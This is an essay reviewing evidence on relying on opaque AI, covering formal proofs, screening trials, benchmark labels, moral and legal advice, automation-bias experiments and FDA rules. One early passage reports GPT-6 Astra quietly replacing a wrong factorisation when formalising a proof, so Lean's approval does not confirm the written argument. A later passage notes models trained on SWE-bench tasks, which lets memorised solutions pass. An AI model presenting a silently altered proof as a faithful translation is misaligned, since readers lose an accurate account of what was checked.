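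Experts disagreed over a statement of this kind in November 2026. OpenAI had announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Putting the theory on a firm mathematical footing is part of one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that the proof's roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language.

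*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, objects that this is the wrong theorem. The official description of the prize problem excludes proofs of "weak existence" without further results about the theory. Roughly, a weak existence proof shows that a series of approximations must lead to some limit, but reveals little about what the limit is like. Woit thinks that OpenAI has proved only this, and that its claim to have solved part of the prize problem was therefore extremely misleading. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone". Both could be right, since a result may be important without being the one the prize asks for, and neither view requires doubting the code.

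A further mismatch can arise between the Lean proof and the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1,

and suppose someone wants to show that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. Their written proof factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, as *x* = 0 makes plain: the factorised version gives −1 and the original gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put this proof into Lean, the model found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it. A reader who took this as confirmation of the written proof would be mistaken, although the theorem is true.

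Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A lemma in the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

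Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can do in every case. But this result concerns every possible text, so it implies little about whether a person can compare one lemma with one piece of code. Bastounis and colleagues made such a comparison and found a mismatch, which GPT-6 Astra also pointed out when they asked it about the lemma.

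The mismatch doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma in other work, because Lean hasn't checked the version printed in the paper.

Machine-checked proofs fit the instrument view best. Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean passed it is relying on Lean and on the people who compared the formal statement with the problem, rather than deferring to the model that wrote the proof. Those people have to agree about definitions, which takes expertise, but they can leave checking the million lines of proof to the computer. By contrast, a mathematician who reads one of the unformalised manuscripts has to weigh the model's record against whatever she can understand of the argument herself, much as the total evidence view recommends.

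### Outcomes that take years

Few medical judgements can be proved correct, but some can be checked by counting later outcomes. In breast screening, one such outcome is an interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a clear mammogram but before the next screening appointment. Some interval cancers develop after the mammogram and others were already present, so a screening programme that misses fewer tumours should have fewer interval cancers.

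The Swedish MASAI trial used this test on an AI system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, the system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to call back. This arrangement cut readings by 44%.

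Kristina Lång and her colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI would be no more than 20% higher than without it. It was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the AI group passed the test, but the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

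This is about as good as evidence for an opaque system gets. Nobody who counted the cancers had to know how the system computed its scores, and a woman deciding whether to attend could rely on the count without knowing this either. The trial strongly supports both the view that a proven record is enough and the view that the system is an instrument. But a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so it doesn't directly support a clinic sending women home on the score alone.

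People still need to agree on what to count. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would not have harmed the woman in her lifetime, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. A doctor who counts every tumour found as a success will judge the results more favourably than one who counts only the dangerous ones. The trial does not yet show whether fewer women died.

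The results also arrived more than three years after the last woman enrolled. A hospital that buys a newer version of the software has to decide how much of the old version's record applies to the new one.

### Labels and answer keys

Developers usually score a system against experts' labels rather than wait for outcomes. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf studied how such scores can mislead. They observed managers at a large American hospital who were considering five radiology AI tools with impressive accuracy scores. When the hospital tried the tools on its own cases, they did much worse than expected from their scores, so the managers began asking how the developers had decided which answers were correct.

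The labels captured what Lebovitz and colleagues call "know-what", the conclusions that experts can write down. The hospital's doctors also relied on a good deal of "know-how" to reach their own diagnoses. When an image was ambiguous, they might look up the patient's history, compare earlier scans or talk to a colleague. A label assigned from an image alone was a poorer standard than the one these doctors held themselves to, so a tool could match such labels almost perfectly and still fall short of what the hospital needed.

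Simple arithmetic shows how misleading this can be. Suppose labels for a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the labellers, will match the labels in

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of cases. A system that has learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes exactly will match them in 100% of cases and be right in 90%. Anyone choosing by the score would buy the worse system.

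*Golem.AI* describes this as a version of the experimenter's regress. Developers judge a system good because it agrees with human decisions, and they treat those decisions as good because that is the data they have. They might train the system on the decisions of especially careful people, but they would then need a way to know that careful people decide better.

The essay goes too far when it includes medical treatment among the decisions for which no objective standard exists. MASAI's researchers didn't have to assume that two radiologists were right, because they could count the cancers that each group missed. The regress is a serious problem where no such count is possible or where nobody has made one. In the hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied, some diagnoses could presumably have been compared with later tests.

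The same difficulty arises in benchmarks for language models, which are sets of questions or tasks with an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the result is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Since OpenAI chose tasks that models found difficult, the rate of faulty tests may well be lower among the other 362.

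The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. If a test also rejects every correct solution except the one the original programmers wrote, a model that has memorised that solution will pass, while one that solves the problem independently will fail.

Mathematical benchmarks have similar faults. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. A proof checker would not have stopped a model's correct answer from being marked wrong when it conflicted with the key, because the key contains only final answers and its writers can make mistakes too.

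Disputed labels are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a tool's record alone. They support the weaker thesis that somebody competent must be able to examine the standard of correctness. The hospital's managers could examine the labels without understanding how the tools worked. Until someone has done this, a doctor is better off treating the output as one reason among others, because she may know things about her patients that the labellers never saw.

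### Moral advice

For some questions, no later outcome or better label will settle who was right. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to tell her employer about her illness may later learn whether telling him made her lose her job, but not whether she had a duty to tell him.

Sarah McGrath discusses this difficulty in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). People can test a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but to test a moral adviser they have to compare her verdicts with their own beliefs about right and wrong, which are what they want help with. They can still rule out an adviser who recommends cruelty for fun, because nearly everyone can judge that case for themselves. But an adviser who gets the easy cases right may be no better than they are at judging the hard ones.

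Users can also check an adviser's consistency and its facts. The patient might describe the same situation with herself as the employer and see whether the chatbot applies the same principle. If it sides with whoever is asking, she has a reason not to rely on its advice. If it passes, she has learned that it is consistent, but it could still be giving consistently bad advice.

Alison Hills gives a different reason for caution in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), one that would hold even if moral advice could be tested. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, and couldn't explain it or work out what to think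 about leather or eggs. Hills thinks that acting well involves acting for the reasons that make an action right, which Eleanor can't do.

James Fritz discusses the corresponding objection to opaque AI, which is that even if deferring to a system reliably led people to do the right thing, their decisions wouldn't rest on an appreciation of what made it right. The objection has some force when Eleanor is choosing how to live, but less when other people bear the consequences. If a hospital ethics committee knew that it could prevent patients from being treated unjustly by following a system, the patients could reasonably complain about members who preferred to work things out for themselves. But McGrath's problem is that nobody has an independent way to find out whether following the system would prevent injustice.

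Hills doesn't object to moral advice. Eleanor could ask her friend for reasons, think them over and make up her own mind. She could use a chatbot in the same way, and its opacity would then matter much less, because the quality of an argument about animal suffering doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

Whether people find an AI's moral advice convincing is a separate question from whether it is correct. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 Americans to rate advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

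Researchers could compare these ratings with the right answers if the subject had a test of correctness, but on a cognitive island they have only the ratings. GPT-4o may have been rated well because it gives good moral advice, or because it writes the kind of prose that people approve of, which is partly what its developers trained it to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people would be willing to defer to a chatbot on moral questions than that they should do so.

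### Judicial decisions

Courts decide some questions with checkable answers. A bail decision depends partly on whether the defendant will return for trial, which anyone can check later if the judge releases him. A sentence also depends on what the defendant deserves, and no one can look that up afterwards.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, examines what this means for proposals to let machines judge. Opponents often argue that an opaque system can't explain its decisions as a judge can. Supporters reply that people are entitled to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox, a law professor, thinks both sides have overlooked normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known.

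Cox imagines a judge who finds two theories of law equally credible. Under one theory, the plaintiff should obviously win, and under the other, the defendant should. Having no reason to prefer either ruling, the judge can rationally toss a coin. But an opinion that admitted to the coin toss would be wrong under both theories, since the case has an obvious answer under each. So the judge writes an opinion giving the reasons of the theory that supports the ruling, although the coin decided the case. Cox argues that the same mismatch between the stated reasons and the actual ones arises when a judge leans towards one theory or uses a more sophisticated way of handling the uncertainty.

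If that is right, opponents of machine judging can't assume that even a conscientious judge's explanation reveals how the judge reached the decision. They could make the more modest point that a court of appeal can test a written opinion against statutes and precedents without knowing what the judge was thinking, much as Lean can check a proof regardless of where it came from. The court could test a machine's opinion in the same way. The comparison with Lean is limited, because mathematicians agree on the rules of inference, while appeal judges often disagree about what makes a legal argument good.

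Cox is just as critical of the argument from better decisions, because it assumes that people know what "better" means. The Hercules of the article's title is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge. Developers building a machine like him would usually have to give it an objective, which would commit it to one view of what a judge ought to do. Cox thinks simply picking a view is a mistake, partly because it ignores how much is at stake if the view is wrong.

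Suppose developers are 60% confident in a theory on which a certain ruling is very slightly better than the alternative, and 40% confident in one on which it is a grave injustice. If they build in only the more likely theory, the system will make that ruling every time. A judge who took both theories seriously would probably refuse to make it. The developers could instead build in both theories, with a level of confidence in each and a way of comparing the stakes. But they would have to choose those numbers, and no observation, such as an eclipse or a biopsy, would show that they had chosen badly.

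A record of success can't justify deference on moral and judicial questions, because the only thing to score the system's answers against is somebody's judgement. A litigant or patient shares a standard with the system only if she agrees with the values and arguments behind its answer, and she has to think about the question herself to find out whether she does.

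## Whether people do better when they keep judging for themselves

When later evidence can settle a question, researchers can measure whether people do better if they follow an AI system or keep judging for themselves. In theory, someone who is less accurate than the system should override it only where she can tell she is the better judge. Experiments with doctors and members of the public suggest that most people find this hard.

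### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the system. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. But people using AI did worse, by 0.23, than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

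The result depended a lot on whether people or the AI performed better alone. People and AI together outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, involving people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One group of researchers tested the same interface on several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the system when spotting fake hotel reviews. They scored 81% alone and 90% with it when classifying pictures of birds.

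People seem to have gone wrong with the reviews in cases where only they or the system was right. If their errors and the system's were independent, there would be 48 such reviews in every 100. The system would have been right on 33 of them, but the combined score of 69% implies that people using it were right on only 29. On the same assumption, there would be 36 such cases in every 100 bird pictures. People using the system would have been right on 31 of those, compared with 22 if they had always trusted themselves.

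Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, the users who most need a system's help are the worst at deciding when to override it. The pooled experiments also showed no significant benefit from giving people the system's confidence or an explanation of its output. This is some evidence against the view that deference needs shared standards of reasoning, although most of the systems were simpler than today's chatbots and their explanations were often crude.

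In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and the system alone was more accurate than they were. The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray.

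This is a problem for the total evidence view, because trained radiologists weighing a simple number still made the double-counting mistake that preemptionists warn about. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could stop making such mistakes, a hospital would usually do best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist using the AI.

### Doctors using chatbots

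Doctors can discuss a case with a chatbot, but access to one did not clearly improve their diagnostic reasoning in the best-known early test. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written descriptions of patients and marked their reasoning. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

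Some researchers blamed inexperience, since few doctors at the time had learned to use a chatbot well. Qazi, Ali and colleagues therefore trained 60 doctors in Pakistan before testing them, in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. In the test, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases, and half of the doctors could consult GPT-4o. Those with GPT-4o scored far higher and took about as long as the others.

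*From Tool to Teammate* tested a different way for doctors and the chatbot to work together. In this trial of 70 clinicians, the doctor and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case independently. The chatbot then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on both views.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
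| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |

The rows are not comparable because the cases and marking differed. The later trials show that doctors can benefit a great deal from a chatbot. It is less clear that training explains the improvement in Pakistan, because Qazi and colleagues trained both groups and tested only the effect of access to GPT-4o. Their doctors also started from a much lower score than those in the 2024 trial, which left them more room to improve.

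Even in the later trials, the AI alone had the highest average score, although in *From Tool to Teammate* its lead was small enough to be due to chance. A doctor who had copied its answers would probably have scored at least as well. But each case was a tidy summary written in advance. In a clinic, a doctor has to find out which facts belong in the summary, and we can infer little from the AI's scores about how well it would do that.

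Doctors did somewhat better with treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do for patients in five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored more than six percentage points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Many of the questions had no single right answer, so a panel of experts had to agree on the marking scheme. A high score therefore means agreement with that panel, which is a weaker test than a biopsy.

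*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that AI helps doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis seems too pessimistic, because it relies on the 2024 trial alone.

### What happens when the system is wrong

Average scores can hide how people behave when the system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

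When the suggested rating was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly, and very experienced ones about 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

Qazi and colleagues ran a similar test with a chatbot in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 doctors they recruited had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

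Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given flawed ones in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the second group did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The doctors did not have to look at the advice, but about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

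The trial doesn't show that these doctors should have avoided the chatbot. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. In the group's earlier trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by about 27 points. If a chatbot made serious errors in one case in ten, and each error lowered the score for that case by 28 points, the average loss would be about three points, much smaller than the gain. The doctors and cases were different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that someone can miss most of a system's mistakes and still be better off using it.

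The trial does undermine the idea that having a trained doctor present makes the system's errors harmless. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, adds that people tend to defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Human checking may therefore be weakest where a hospital would most like to rely on it.

### Losing the ability to judge

Deferring may also make people worse at judging for themselves when they have to. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. Their main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

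Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI system, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. That is a drop of six percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points.

Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further research, which seems right because the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not. In the later period, the patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would last. If the decline was real, though, it happened while the doctors were still doing many examinations unaided, so regular practice without AI did not prevent it.

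Even a real loss of skill would not by itself be a reason to give up the system. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, highlighting growths raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose a clinic gains nine points whenever it uses the system and loses six whenever it doesn't. It will find more adenomas overall as long as it uses the system in more than

6 / (9 + 6) = 40%

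of examinations. The patients who come in while the system is broken would still have a worse examination than they would have had before the clinic bought it.

Professionals may lose their skill if they stop judging for themselves, which gives them a reason to continue regardless of whether it helps in the current case. A dermatologist might examine each mole before reading the classifier's label because she will need the skill if the clinic withdraws the classifier, and because someone has to be able to notice if the classifier gets worse. This reason doesn't apply to a patient who looks at one mole in ten years, because he has no such skill to preserve.

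### Puzzles with planted errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments with deliberate errors in which the participants were members of the public. The experiments used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

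Participants worked on seven puzzles, usually with a chatbot they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. The three experiments and a small additional sample involved 1,372 people.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
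| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot, which made up nearly half the puzzles in the first experiment. When participants did consult it, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but they were still much more accurate when its advice was correct than when it was wrong.

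Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 65% without it and 77% with it, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, the researchers asked about confidence on each puzzle separately, and people were about as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. The term may overstate what the 80% figure shows, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts most people anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. Some participants who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have thought about its explanation and found it convincing. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, though it understates the effect on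 people who relied on the chatbot. In the second experiment, participants who used it at least twice and had no time limit got only 20% of the puzzles right when it was wrong, and 80% when it was correct.

The same figures also show the cost of ignoring good advice. Averaging the results for correct and wrong advice in the first experiment gives about 51%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still left people slightly more accurate than no chatbot. If people treated a chatbot that was right 90% of the time in the same way, they would get

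0.9 × 71.0% + 0.1 × 31.5% ≈ 67%

of the puzzles right, when copying every answer would give them 90%.

Participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they consulted and 7.3% of the correct ones. At those rates, in 1,000 consultations with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would reject about 20 wrong answers and 66 correct ones, so most of their overrides would also be mistakes. People might well trust a better chatbot more, which would reduce both numbers. But when wrong answers are rare, a person can be nearly three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one and still do harm by overriding.

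The puzzles also show that sharing a standard of correctness with a source protects people who defer to it only if somebody applies that standard. Anyone who accepts ordinary arithmetic can check the chatbot's answer about the bat and ball. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. Participants shared the standard by which the answer was wrong, but most of those who consulted the chatbot followed it anyway.

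### Medical chatbots and the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people with chatbots whose errors were not planted by the researchers. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being patients in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers gave some of them GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told the rest to use whatever they normally would at home.

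Given the full scenarios, the chatbots alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot were better than those using one at naming relevant conditions and about as good at choosing the right course of action.

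Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

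People also lost information between the conversation and their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, about a third of them correct. People listed an average of 1.3, 39% of them correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

This looks like the opposite of the puzzle result, where people accepted the chatbot's answer too readily. The difference may be that the puzzle chatbot gave one answer, which people could copy. A patient who is told that her headache could be stress, a migraine or meningitis can't defer until she has decided which suggestion to act on, and that takes the judgement she was missing. Deferring better would also have helped only so much, since the chatbots alone chose the wrong course of action in more than four cases in ten.

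The study used models from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher alone. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. A model that asked the right questions and then gave one clear recommendation might bring people's results much closer to the model's own, but a higher exam score would not show this. When the researchers replaced the human users with language models simulating patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

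Even if a proven record is enough to justify relying on a chatbot, a patient needs to know how often people like her reach the right decision with it. In this study, that rate differed by about 60 percentage points from the chatbot's own accuracy on cases written up by doctors, when the task was to name a relevant condition.

### Which ways of working did better

The experiments are evidence against casually overriding a system that is usually right, and against expecting users to catch its mistakes. The evidence about overriding gives preemptionists some support, but a person who always follows the system passes on every error it makes. Somebody else then has to look for those errors, or the work has to be organised so that people can notice more of them.

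One approach is selective hand-over, in which people decide beforehand which cases or parts of a task the system will handle alone. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this for X-rays. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work this way. In those three, the average gain over the better of person or system alone was 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so hand-over might just as well have done harm.

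Medicine offers more encouraging examples. In the MASAI trial, an AI system's score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. Sánchez also describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system looked for eye damage and no specialist reviewed its results. It detected 87.2% of the people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Handing the decision over suits narrow tasks like this because nobody has to spot errors one at a time. The judgement moves to whoever decides which patients the system may assess, who needs to know where the system fails.

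A system can also direct attention instead of giving a verdict. When software draws a box around a possible growth in the bowel, the endoscopist can look at that spot and check. She treats the output as a hint, and can usually dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. This may be why AI has improved results more consistently in colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis. This approach helps less with growths the software misses, because no box prompts the doctor to look there.

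Two studies give little reason to think that doctors' final answers are more accurate when they follow the common recommendation to form their own view before seeing the AI's output. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. If a system is right 90% of the time, someone who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate will reject nine correct ones for every mistake they catch. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who gave their opinion first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference small enough to be chance. Judging first may still help to preserve skill or to keep a second opinion independent.

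Feedback and incentives have better support. In the third puzzle experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. Because they received the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which one mattered. Even with both, participants did worse when the chatbot misled them (45.5% correct) than when they had no chatbot (64.2%).

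Immediate feedback is rare outside puzzles; a missed melanoma, for example, may not be discovered for years. A clinic could partly make up for this by mixing old cases with known outcomes into a dermatologist's work and showing her afterwards how she did.

Warnings about particular outputs may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. Three other language models, from different families, supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't,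 with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 14 points.

The traffic light probably helped by showing doctors where to look, which they find hard to work out for themselves. But a doctor who rejects a recommendation because the light is red may only have switched from deferring to one model to deferring to three others. That could still be sensible, as long as the other models don't make the same mistakes.

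### How far planted errors resemble real use

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a useful product would. In the tests with planted errors, the system was wrong in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and in about half of the cases or puzzles in the other experiments. Researchers include this many errors because a trial with one error per hundred cases would need thousands of cases to detect an effect. The drops in accuracy therefore measure what happens when the system errs, not how much harm it does overall.

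Rarer errors might be even harder to catch. Someone who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has less reason to examine the next one than someone who has just seen three bad ones. A real system may also fail mostly on unusual cases, which are often difficult for its users too, whereas Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles the chatbot would get wrong.

On the other hand, people may be more careful when the consequences are real. A participant who gets a puzzle wrong loses at most a few cents and a lottery ticket, and a doctor who misjudges a written case in a trial harms no patient. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were a clean demonstration of the effect but not a complete map of how people use AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*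 notes that most randomised studies of doctors have used fixed written cases, while real consultations unfold as the doctor asks questions.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial, in actual clinics, of PreA, a chatbot that gave specialists assessments before they saw their patients. To look for signs of deference, the researchers tried to tell from the notes which specialists had received PreA's help, and could do little better than guess. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took these results as strong evidence that doctors had not copied the chatbot.

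The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the specialists would usually have reached the same assessments as PreA on their own, their notes would look much the same whether they had copied its assessments or ignored them. A few cases in which specialists adopted a bad assessment would also barely affect a comparison of all the notes. To find out whether its doctors catch a system's errors, a hospital would have to check what they did in the cases where the system later proved wrong.

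## What the law and professional rules require

Legislators, judges and professional bodies have had to regulate reliance on AI before anyone has established how well people can catch its errors. Their rules require four things, often in combination: a record of accurate results, reasons that somebody can review, a human who judges the case, or a person who is accountable for the outcome. The differences matter because a system with an excellent record may give no reasons to review, and the person accountable for an outcome may not have judged the case.

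### Medical software in the United States

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
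3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is legally non-binding guidance. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

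A mole classifier fails the first condition because the FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images, along with any other photograph that software analyses for a medical purpose. A patient's snapshot of her forearm would therefore count. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also remains a device, whatever information it uses.

Software that fails a condition can still be legal. The FDA can require the developer of a device to seek clearance or approval before selling it, but chooses not to enforce this for some lower-risk software. A developer can therefore either let the doctor review the basis of the recommendations or answer to a regulator that may ask for evidence that the product works. A dermatologist who uses an approved classifier doesn't need to understand how it reaches its results, because the FDA has examined the evidence on her behalf.

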